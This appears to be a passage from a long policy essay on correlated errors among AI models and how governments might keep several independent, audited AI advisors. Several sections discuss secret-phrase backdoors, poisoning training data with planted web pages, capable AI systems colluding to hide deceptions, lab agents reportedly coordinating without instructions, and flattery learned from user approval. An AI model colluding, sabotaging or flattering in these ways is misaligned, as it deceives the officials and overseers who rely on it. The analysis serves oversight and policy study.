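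Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. κ rose with accuracy on both exams, and in all 14 subjects of one of them. All the models in both studies are now more than a year old, so if the trend has continued, the errors of today's models overlap more.

### Are the models alike, or are some questions just hard?

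Many researchers read such results as evidence of monoculture, in which many decision-makers depend on the same model or on models that behave alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenged that reading in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, although Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study of wrong answers. They argued that even independent models will tend to fail on the same hard questions, which is similar to Eckhardt and Lee's point about separately written programs.

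To allow for this, they borrowed a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It estimates the chance that a model gets an item right as

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that turns the total into a probability. Any correlation left after this calculation counts as excess. When the researchers assumed that all items were equally easy, the models looked strongly correlated. When they let d vary, the correlations shrank a great deal on both leaderboards, and some on HELM became slightly negative.

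Goel and colleagues had also checked whether question difficulty explained their trend. They concluded that it did not, because models were about as similar on easy questions as on hard ones, and slightly more similar on the very hardest. The later test is more demanding because it estimates a separate difficulty for each answer option.

That strictness is also a weakness, because whenever all the models tend to choose the same wrong option, the method attributes their errors to the difficulty of the question. If they had all learnt a falsehood from the same websites, the results would therefore not show the correlation between their errors.

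Jo and colleagues demonstrate a version of this problem themselves. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty used the same technique, so their errors should have been similar. But when analysed alone, those 40 showed almost no excess correlation, because the method had set d using the mistakes they shared. The correlation appeared only when the analysis also included other kinds of models. The same happened with OpenAI's models on HELM. The researchers also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of shared errors. Someone therefore has to judge which causes of agreement count as innocent, because nobody can determine this from the data.

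The paper's conclusions are mixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some monoculture remains, and the models form two clusters that seem to reflect who made them rather than what they are good at. On HELM, the paper can't determine whether the models are independent or so alike that the method has nothing to compare them with. It advises researchers to justify their baseline in advance, try several baselines, and investigate when the results differ.

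A shared mistake does the same harm to a person taking advice whether the question was hard or the models had a common flaw, so the uncorrected figures of 60% and 42% are the right ones for judging how much to trust an answer because models agree on it. The corrected figures help in deciding how to reduce shared mistakes. If difficulty explains the overlap, a third model of the same quality won't remove it, and the money is better spent on new evidence or human expertise. If the models share a flaw, a model without that flaw is worth paying for. Giving the same questions to knowledgeable people would help to separate the two explanations, because if experts find a question easy and every model gets it wrong, difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors.

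### Predicting which models fail together

A buyer who wants two dissimilar AI advisors usually can't inspect how they were trained. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from language models' ordinary writing.

The researchers gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model, about 190,000 in all. They compared the answers with a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting recurring patterns. Two answers have many patterns in common if they compress to a much smaller file together than separately. Some of this similarity comes merely from using the same characters equally often, so the researchers also scrambled the order of the characters in each answer. They then removed the part of the distance between models that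 the scrambled versions could predict, leaving the part that depends on how each model puts text together.

The same 38 models also took ten unrelated benchmarks, answering each question five times. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They corrected this for chance, using each model's error rate and how often the other 36 models agreed on the same wrong answer to a question. On the corrected scale, zero means no more overlap than chance. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 48% lower, at 0.086, for the pairs whose writing differed most.

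How close two systems' answers were in meaning did not help predict how much their errors overlapped. The overlap was 0.141 for pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for pairs whose answers were furthest apart. An agency that picks two chatbots because they seem to express different opinions may end up with two that make the same errors.

Even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than the baseline predicted. The baseline uses average error rates, so hard questions may account for some of the excess. Compression distance also only weakly predicts how often a particular pair will fail together. After controlling for accuracy and meaning, its rank correlation with shared failure was −0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The correlation was negative on each of the ten benchmarks but statistically clear on only four. Without the scrambling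 step, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure, so the result depends heavily on that correction. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel chosen by their method gives better answers, which is what a buyer would most want to know.

### Forecasts, and a misleading correlation

Unlike exam questions, the questions governments ask are often about future events and have no settled answers yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to give probabilities for 568 events. The questions came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and had all resolved by the end of 2025. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

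The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at about 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. The models' training data might have included some of the outcomes, but when Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with suspiciously high confidence, the average rose slightly, to 0.78.

With a correlation of 0.77, the three models amount to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, effective advisors. Spiro therefore describes them as a single oracle with noise.

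This conclusion doesn't follow, because the errors on each question are all measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people know nothing about the future and always say about 50%, each with a small, independent random variation. Both will be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. If half the events happen and the variation has a standard deviation of five points, their errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0025), or 0.99, even though they have no mistaken belief in common.

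The same problem arises with well-informed advisors. Suppose that half the events happen and that each of three advisors has a private clue that points the right way 75% of the time, independently of the others' clues. Each advisor gives the event a 75% chance if the clue points toward it and a 25% chance if the clue points against it. These forecasts are honest and well calibrated, and only the outcome itself connects the advisors' errors. The errors still correlate at 0.75, almost exactly what Spiro found. The advisors' average squared error would be 0.19, close to the 0.18 of GPT-4o and Gemini.

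The effective number for these three is also 1.2, and it correctly predicts that averaging their percentages reduces the squared error only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.16. But a majority of the three picks the right side 84% of the time, compared with 75% for one advisor, which is the full gain that Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters. A correlation of 0.77 can therefore occur whether three models mostly pick the wrong side on the same questions or do so independently.

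It would be more informative to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the example, the correlation is zero within each group. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the baseline problem would return, but the outcome would no longer inflate the correlation.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same 568 questions. Wenger and Kenett compared people and language models directly on creative tasks and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

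All three models in the forecasting study overestimated how likely events were, by averages of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. This is a better sign of shared error, but it may only reflect caution. If most of the events did not happen, forecasts pulled toward 50% would be too high on average.

Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts shifted slightly towards the models' forecasts, but no detectable influence remained after Spiro accounted for both moving towards the truth. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so this is weak evidence that the errors had not spread. Metaculus forecasters also had less reason than most people to copy a chatbot, since their combined forecasts were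 far more accurate than those of any of the three models.

### Why models resemble one another

AI systems probably make similar errors partly because developers train them on much the same public web pages. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, focusing mainly on the case where a small group of people happens to be missing from the training data.

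If the group makes up one person in 1,000 and the data consist of 1,000 randomly chosen records, there is a 37% chance that none of them come from the group. Every model trained on those records may then reject the same qualified applicants. Retraining with different random settings can't fix this, because the records contain no information about the group. It can help when a model failed because of bad luck in training. If three developers each collected their own 1,000 records, the group would be missing from all three sets only 5% of the time. A shared set of 3,000 records would also miss the group 5% of the time, so more data works as well as separate data against this cause of error.

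AI systems trained on common data can also pick up mistakes that people already make. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasters and the three models tended to be too high or too low on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models absorbed human biases from what people write. However, the comparison covers only five topics, and the match disappeared for questions that resolved later.

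Similar training probably also matters. After learning from raw text, most models go through instruction tuning, in which developers train them on examples of requests and good responses. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among untuned ones. They also compared a model from the Falcon family with models of similar accuracy from Meta and Mistral. κ was 0.04 and 0.02 for the untuned versions, and 0.17 and 0.16 for the tuned versions. The researchers suspect developers use similar instruction data.

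Tuning may also narrow the range of answers that a single model gives, which would make asking one chatbot the same question ten times a poor substitute for consulting ten advisors. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), which studied book reviews and computer code, offers some evidence that tuning a model to human preferences makes its output less varied.

Using a different internal design seems to reduce the similarity between models less than one might hope. One version of Falcon is built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. Before tuning, it was more similar to the Falcon transformer than to the transformers from Meta and Mistral, which suggests that a common developer mattered more than a common design. This test covered only one model family, and all of these comparisons are correlational. To establish a cause, researchers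 would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate at which two models gave identical wrong answers was about seven percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and about eight points higher if they had the same base architecture. Models from rival companies can also be related, for instance when one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's.

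Very different models can also fail at once if a shared supplier cuts off access to them. The compression study accessed 29 of its 38 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. An outage there would have made all 29 unavailable, no matter how little their errors overlapped.

A propagandist could exploit the training data that developers share by spreading a false story across thousands of web pages, without breaking into any company's servers. If several developers collect those pages, their models may all learn the story, and an official who checks one model against another will find that they agree. Benchmarks would probably miss this, because exam questions rarely cover the subjects a propagandist cares about. Two models that make few of the same errors in mathematics or law could still repeat the same planted claim about a border dispute.

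### What shared errors do to checks and decisions

Shared errors make the common practice of having one model check another less reliable. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for true accuracy. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues explain this kind of bias by noting that a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

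Many separate decisions can also go wrong for the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When language models did the ranking, about 20% received none, roughly the share expected if there were only five or six firms choosing independently at random.

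Not all of that 20% is error, since an applicant unsuited to the job ought to do badly at every firm. The researchers also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers tend to get several and can choose between them.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, found less cause for alarm. They tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat when the prompt changed. These results are compatible with more alarming findings, because employers who interview only the top quarter of applicants will all turn many of the same people away even if their models disagree fairly often.

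Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when decision-makers all adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each of them used before.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Three laboratories are looking for a treatment, and society benefits if at least one finds it. Each has an independent 60% chance of finding it with its own methods. An AI advisor would raise any laboratory's chance to 80%, but the laboratories that use it would all succeed or fail together.

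| Laboratories using the advisor | Chance that at least one finds the treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 97% |
| Two | 92% |
| Three | 80% |

Each laboratory improves its own chances by adopting the advisor, so all three will probably adopt it. The first adoption helps society, but the next two leave it worse off than if nobody had used AI. A shared advisor that succeeded 95% of the time would do slightly better than the original arrangement. Three different advisors that each succeeded only 80% of the time, but failed independently, would raise the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds to more than 99%.

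## Keeping several separately built and audited advisors

A government that subscribes to three chatbots may get little more than one opinion, because models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. To get several opinions, it has to choose advisors that differ in ways that matter, keep them apart while they answer, and have a way to handle their disagreements. Presidents face much the same problem with human advisors, and a well-known plan for solving it is more than fifty years old.

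### Multiple advocacy

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that American presidents should manage the disagreements among their officials instead of suppressing them. Alexander George was a political scientist at Stanford, and his system gives the executive three duties:

1. Make sure that advocates cover the range of options worth considering.
2. Even out, or make up for, differences in the resources that advocates need to argue well.
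3. Spot malfunctions in the process and correct them before they distort the choice. George identified nine types, drawn from cases in which a president had to decide on commitment, intervention or escalation.

He wanted the president's national security adviser to run the system as its "custodian". The custodian should not also recommend policies, defend existing ones in public, guard the president's political interests or carry out decisions, since each of these jobs would conflict with managing the debate fairly.

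In the notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George says an advocate's resources include access to the president, responsibility for carrying out a policy and the ability to recruit outside allies. For AI advisors, the equivalents are files and computing time. If only one advisor can read the classified reports, it will probably give the most detailed answer, and officials may mistake that detail for accuracy. George also warns that crises strain the system when balanced debate matters most. AI advisors ease this strain somewhat, since several can answer within minutes, but people still need as long as before to weigh the answers.

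In *Comment* (1972), I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully without explaining where the custodian would get the power to perform it. Mitchell raises the related difficulty that presidents choose advisory systems to suit how they process information and deal with conflict. A leader who dislikes argument can stop listening to it. Both objections are reasons to give a custodian of AI advisors a legal mandate, so that the job does not depend on a leader's goodwill.

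The evidence that multiple advocacy works comes from case histories. George (1972), in *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler*, credited it with helping in several decisions, including those on Indochina in 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which George wrote with Eric Stern, concluded that such practices had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for a clean evaluation. George was assessing his own proposal, using cases whose outcomes he already knew.

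In his 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested the idea on the first two years of the Carter administration, which came close to George's model. He examined four issues, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found the basic principles sound, but the system did not produce a range of options when the advisors already agreed. He proposed appointing people who differ from the start and letting the custodian join the debate when nobody else offers an alternative. The failure to produce options is the most worrying result for AI advisors, because a well-run procedure cannot create differences between the models.

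### One decision from question to record

Suppose an energy ministry must decide by September whether to let an old power station close before winter. A small custodian's office, answerable to parliament rather than the ministry, holds contracts with three AI suppliers. It chose them a year earlier, so nobody could pick suppliers to suit this question.

The ministry drafts the question, and the office shows the draft to supporters and opponents of the closure, because bad wording would skew all three advisors' answers in the same way. The final version asks for the probability that demand will exceed supply for at least three hours this winter if the station closes, and what evidence would change the answer. Each advisor gets the same files and the same amount of computing time.

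The advisors work on separate systems and cannot see one another's replies. The office logs each reply before anyone reads it. Two advisors put the risk at 4% and 5%, and the third puts it at 18%. Reporting only the 9% average would hide the disagreement, so the office's analysts compare the advisors' reasoning. The first two advisors assumed that neighbouring countries would export electricity as usual. The third assumed that a cold spell would hit the neighbours too.

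The office presents this point to the first two advisors without revealing its source or the accompanying estimate, so that they respond to the argument rather than to another advisor's number. They raise their estimates to 12% and 15%. The office keeps the original figures on record because they show how far the first two had relied on the same mistaken assumption.

The office then sends the minister a short note, without a recommendation, on what the advisors agree about, where they still disagree and which facts would settle the disagreement. The minister keeps the station on standby for one winter and publishes the reasons with the advisors' answers. If the estimates had stayed far apart, a rule agreed beforehand would have required the office to consult grid engineers and the minister to prefer whichever option was easier to reverse.

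Agreement also needs checking. If all three advisors had said 4%, the office might have closed the file and missed the error. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises treating unanimity on an ambiguous or novel question as a possible warning sign, and using checks that rely on a different method, such as human review or fixed rules. An office could not practically run these checks every time its advisors agree, but it could run them on the largest decisions and a random sample of the rest.

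### Teams of AI systems, second suppliers and bank rules

Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that diverse teams of AI systems are more likely to produce intellectual breakthroughs than one extremely capable system. A diverse team tries more approaches, gives up less quickly on unpopular ones, and can combine cautious members with speculative ones. One of their examples is research on peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause, and most researchers settled on excess stomach acid. A few kept pursuing the bacterial theory, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published the evidence that vindicated it.

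Singer and Garzino Demo want team members to build on one another's work, which seems to conflict with keeping advisors apart. But they also cite research in which closely connected, similar groups settle on early results too soon. Having advisors answer separately before they exchange arguments gives some of the benefits of both independence and collaboration. Singer and Garzino Demo's case is stronger for discovery than for advice, because it draws on a theorem by Hong and Page which assumes that diverse problem-solvers can all recognise a better solution once somebody finds it. This is roughly true of a mathematical proof, but nobody can tell which of two forecasts is better until the outcome is known.

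*AI in Government*, by the pseudonymous author prue (2025), applies the idea to government purchasing. Under what it calls "ensemble governance", officials would combine the answers of several different models, with the strictest requirements for national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. They would buy small specialised models as well as large general ones, and spread the work over chips from several manufacturers, because most advanced models run on Nvidia's. As a precedent, prue cites a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two plants to be able to make each critical electronic component.

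That precedent only partly supports prue's argument. A second plant usually makes a copy of the same chip, which protects the supply but repeats any design flaw. A rule that requires two suppliers of AI advice but not different models could have the same result. Contractors such as Palantir build other companies' models into their own products, so an agency that buys from two contractors may get the same model twice.

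Financial regulators already have rules about dependence on technology suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before signing a contract that supports a critical function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it, or on closely connected companies, for other such services. The firm must also plan how it would leave the supplier. European supervisors can designate technology companies as critical to the financial system and oversee them directly, and a 2023 British law lets the Treasury make similar designations.

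The European rules cover digital services broadly enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet, and a government could copy them for its own advisors. But they mainly concern continuity and security. They do not require a bank to have two suppliers, and a bank could comply fully while using two models that make the same errors. Anyone adapting the rules for AI advice would have to add a test of how often the models fail on the same questions.

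### What has to differ

Two advisors can have different owners and still run in the same data centre, so a buyer has to check each kind of separation individually.

| What differs | Failures it mainly addresses | Why the separation may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Manipulation by whoever controls the system; loss of access when one supplier withdraws | One company resells the other's model, or one investor controls both |
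| Training data | Shared error; tampering through planted web pages | Both developers collected the same pages |
| Training method | Shared error; possibly deliberate deception | One model learnt from the other's outputs |
| Hosting | Loss of access through breakdowns; tampering through break-ins | Both suppliers rent from the same cloud company |
| Legal jurisdiction | Loss of access by government order; manipulation under state pressure | The foreign supplier depends on the first country's chips or cloud services |
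| Auditor | Manipulation and tampering that a single auditor misses or hides | Both auditors run the same tests, or the developer chooses and pays both |

Separate ownership is the easiest to verify, and it would have protected a user from the employee who rewrote Grok's instructions. Separate training data is much harder to verify, because developers rarely disclose what they collected and the public web is the same for everyone. A buyer can get partial evidence of shared data by testing whether two models repeat the same obscure falsehoods.

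Using advisors from different jurisdictions involves a trade-off. A European ministry with two American advisors could lose both through one order from the US government. Adding a Chinese or French advisor would reduce that risk, but the ministry might refuse to show it confidential files. The new advisor would then argue with fewer resources than the others, the imbalance George warned about.

### Audits by rival parties

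In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman considers a future in which AI systems do much of the work of the police and army. He wants rival political factions to audit those systems jointly, and a large supermajority to approve the principles that govern them. He compares this with American election supervision, which includes both main parties because a referee from only one would not be credible. The same reasoning applies to AI advisors, although they hold far less power. People are more likely to believe an advisor if their own side's experts have tried to find bias in it and failed.

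Each political party could appoint its own technical team, with equal access to the model and its training records, and write questions it expects the model to answer with a slant. Shulman suggests reversing the political interests in a question to see whether the model's reasoning changes. For example, an auditor might ask twice whether a tax plan will raise the deficit, naming a different party as its sponsor each time.

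Such audits are better at finding everyday bias than hidden sabotage. Shulman notes that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret phrase. He compares an auditor to a Russian or Chinese agency inspecting Windows, which might find one flaw but could never be sure of finding them all. Even a complete history of the code would not rule out sabotage, since people have slipped vulnerabilities into open-source projects that anyone could inspect. Building advisors separately helps because a saboteur who plants a secret phrase in one gains no control over the others.

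Rivals may also have unequal technology. The more advanced side may refuse to hand over its model because its bargaining power comes from that model. Shulman thinks the weaker side could still learn something by having its own AI cross-examine the stronger side's AI, because checking an argument can be easier than finding it. He suggests this might narrow the gap, but does not claim it would produce full trust.

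Joint control also makes obstruction easier. The US Federal Election Commission, one of Shulman's examples, has six seats, and one party may hold at most three. Most important actions need four votes, so either side can block the other. A party that dislikes an advisor's assessment of its budget could refuse to certify the advisor. It would be safer to let each side publish its own audit and require joint approval only for changes to the advisor's governing rules.

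### Would capable advisors collude?

Today's advisors mostly agree by accident. If training left more capable advisors with aims of their own, they might deliberately support one another's deceptions, and in that case adding advisors would not help.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can readily prevent AI systems from colluding. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Designers can reverse each of these conditions. They can use many systems with different training and information, and set some to propose answers and others to criticise them. They can also use a fixed copy with no memory for each question, so that no system can later reward or punish another. Any one critic can then expose a deceptive answer.

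Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, replied to Drexler that systems much smarter than people will not stay divided if they all gain by cooperating. They may find a way to cooperate that their designers never considered. They may not even need to communicate, since each could work out how the others probably reason and cooperate if it expects them to do the same. He argued that people could not join such a bargain because they cannot predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

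Yudkowsky also doubts designers can make the systems true opponents. Two systems with different goals may both prefer an even chance of taking control to leaving it with humans. Only exactly opposed goals would remove that common interest, and current training methods do not let developers set goals so precisely. He accepts that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones.

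Suppose a lie survives only if every advisor keeps quiet about it, and each keeps quiet 90% of the time. If they decide independently, the lie survives 35% of the time with ten advisors and 12% with twenty. If they all reason alike, they keep quiet together, and the lie survives 90% of the time however many there are. Drexler's optimism therefore depends on real diversity in how the systems reason. He argues that systems clever enough to infer one another's existence would also infer that some of the others are unlike them and have adversarial roles, which would make collusion risky. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on very capable systems finding ways to cooperate despite those differences. Drexler complains, with some justification, that nobody has stated that claim's assumptions explicitly enough to test.

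Drexler also assumes that designers can control what information each system receives, but recent events make that assumption less safe. Gradient Institute notes that, over a few months, AI agents meant to work alone inside leading laboratories used whatever channels were available to find one another and began to cooperate, without explicit instructions to do so. Cooperating doesn't necessarily mean conspiring to deceive people, but a custodian would need engineers who can enforce and monitor the separation between systems.

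### Advisor shopping

A more immediate danger is that an official will consult several advisors and cite only the one that agrees. If each of five advisors wrongly endorses a bad plan 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, a minister who wants the plan will get at least one endorsement 67% of the time. If all five always gave the same answer, the figure would stay at 20%. The independence that makes a panel valuable to honest officials therefore also helps dishonest ones find support. To prevent this, the custodian should choose the panel in advance, log every question and publish all the answers, including those to earlier versions of the question.

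A leader can have honest reasons for preferring a like-minded advisor. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) analyses a leader who can consult an advisor with similar views, a more biased one, or both. The similar advisor's information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, while the biased advisor's is more precise or more independent. Neither is always the better choice. A ministry that trains a chatbot on its own policy papers gets something like the similar advisor. The ministry will find the answers agreeable, but they may contain little that it did not already believe.

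Suppliers can make the problem worse. Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, who advised President Kennedy, on how a president who chooses between conflicting advice also rewards some advisors and rebuffs others. With chatbots, the choice affects the maker, which wants its contract renewed. If ministries keep the suppliers whose answers they like, the suppliers will learn to please them, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter from users' approval. The custodian should therefore award the contracts and judge advisors on their accuracy.

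### Weaker advisors, deadlock and money

The second- and third-best advisors may be noticeably worse than the best. Suppose the best is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the other two are right on 75%, and all their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 90% of the time, so the extra advisors don't improve accuracy. If the weaker two are right only 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 87%, and the government would do better to follow the best advisor alone.

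A weaker advisor can still help officials catch a stronger one's errors. If one advisor is right 90% of the time, the other is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions. By investigating those disagreements, officials could catch three quarters of the better advisor's errors, though in three out of four investigations they will find that it was right. They would catch fewer if the two advisors tended to make the same errors. Whether the weaker advisor is worth having depends on how much harm an error does compared with the work of investigating, so this approach suits decisions about power stations better than routine letters.

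Disagreement can also stop a government from acting. *The Polythink Syndrome* describes presidential advisory groups that make poor decisions because they are too divided, not because they conform too much. AI advisors could give each faction as many well-written arguments as it wants. A deadline and a default option limit the delay, but somebody has to choose the default, and anyone who prefers it has a reason to prolong the argument.

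Subscriptions are probably the smallest expense of keeping several advisors. Developers revise their models often, and an audit of an old version is weak evidence about the current one. Three advisors, each updated four times a year, would need 12 audits annually, or 24 if two rival parties each conduct their own. Governments could pay for fewer audits by freezing each version for a year, but they would be using older models. Building a separate advisor from scratch is a much larger undertaking. Few countries could afford a competitive one, so most will have to choose among existing models.

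### Partisan advisors and shared standards

If each party trusts only the advisor its allies built, the country may have several advisors but no agreed facts. Shulman sees mixed evidence about how many people would want biased advisors. Hardly anyone knowingly subscribes to a propaganda service, but many people choose news that favours their side. He expects some companies to sell advisors that reason normally about code but make excuses when the subject is religion or politics. Cheap AI labour would also let tiny movements produce sophisticated-looking arguments that they once lacked the experts to write.

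He still thinks AI will probably bring people closer to the truth. If computer scientists on the left and right each train a system to predict events accurately, he expects the systems to give the same answers, just as geologists of different religions agree about plate tectonics. Agreement between advisors built separately by rivals would then be persuasive to people who cannot check the work themselves.

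Goldhaber thinks the common ground that his plan requires depends on evaluations, audits and shared institutions. He treats shared standards of reasoning as a separate requirement from sound reasoning because AI advisors are not perfectly rational. Sound reasoning leads to agreement by itself in Robert Aumann's theorem, but that theorem concerns perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions. Goldhaber also insists that nobody should build advisors to promote a chosen policy, even avoiding an intelligence explosion, because doing so would destroy the trust that makes their agreement useful. The obstacles he lists include groups that falsely advertise their systems as truthful, and the possibility that trustworthy advisors will take longer to build than merely clever ones.

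Whether shared standards undermine the diversity that the arrangement needs depends largely on what the advisors share. They can all be required to state probabilities, cite sources and say what would change their answer, while still using different data and methods. Shulman wants such rules to be few and simple, so that nobody can hide a preferred conclusion in them. These rules would have helped the energy ministry find the mistaken assumption about imports, but a shared database of electricity forecasts might have led all three advisors to make the same mistake.

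Separately built and audited advisors protect best against loss of access and manipulation by whoever controls one of the systems, provided that their owners, hosts and jurisdictions really differ. They also make it harder for an outsider to deceive everyone by breaking into one company, but they protect less against a propagandist who plants falsehoods across the web. They reduce shared errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and for now those mistakes do not differ much. They may protect against deliberate deception by the systems themselves if the systems are too weak or too different to collude, but nobody has shown that this would work for much more capable ones. To maintain these advisors, a government has to pay for repeated audits and a staff that investigates disagreements, accept slower decisions, and give the custodian enough independence to publish answers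 that ministers would prefer to leave out.

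## Open models as a check on proprietary ones

A country that can't afford to build its own AI advisor can download an open one. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* distinguishes three degrees of openness. A closed model such as Claude stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. The developer usually keeps the training data and code secret. Developers of fully open models also publish the data and code, as the American institute AI2 does for its OLMo models.

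Switzerland's Apertus is a fully open model with public backing. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supported it with a grant, and its developers also thank the management of two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich (*Apertus*, 2025).

Few open AI models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, applies the term to an AI system only if its developer supplies the parameters, the code and enough information about the data for others to study and modify it, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, none of which included the required information about the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models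 are now just 4 months behind*.

### Four checks, and what each one needs

An open model can provide a second opinion, a fixed version whose answers others can reproduce, a chance to inspect its internals, and continued access if a supplier withdraws. The weights alone make all of this possible, though inspection remains incomplete without the training data.

An office can get a second opinion from an open model without downloading the weights, since many companies rent out access. But running the model on its own servers lets the office use it on confidential files. A European ministry could consult a Chinese model this way without sending anything to China, which removes one obstacle to using models from several jurisdictions.

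A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of using the developer's online service, and warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the online service might produce different results. Repeating such a test requires copying the settings too. Z.ai, the developer, recommends a particular prompt for mathematics, and CAISI's scores were 5–10% lower without it. An office that stored the weights, software, settings and prompt behind a decision could let a critic rerun the question with one fact corrected, which it could not do with a closed model that the developer had since replaced.

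Inspection means examining what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and switching parts off to see what changes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced a preference that a model had picked up in training largely to how the model processed one word in its instructions, "Qwen". They worked on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service. But such methods can't establish which documents a model learned something from, so an inspector who suspects that two models absorbed the same planted story from the same web pages needs the training data.

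Continued access matters most when a supplier leaves, but it also matters when a supplier refuses a particular request. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company defended itself with a GLM model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

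An institution can have a copy of an open model and still lack the hardware to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. A stored model also becomes outdated, and its developer may not publish a successor. According to @IT, Meta published its Llama models but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. In China, President Xi Jinping praised openness and called for "security and controllability" in the same July 2026 speech. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

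### How far behind open models are

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete.

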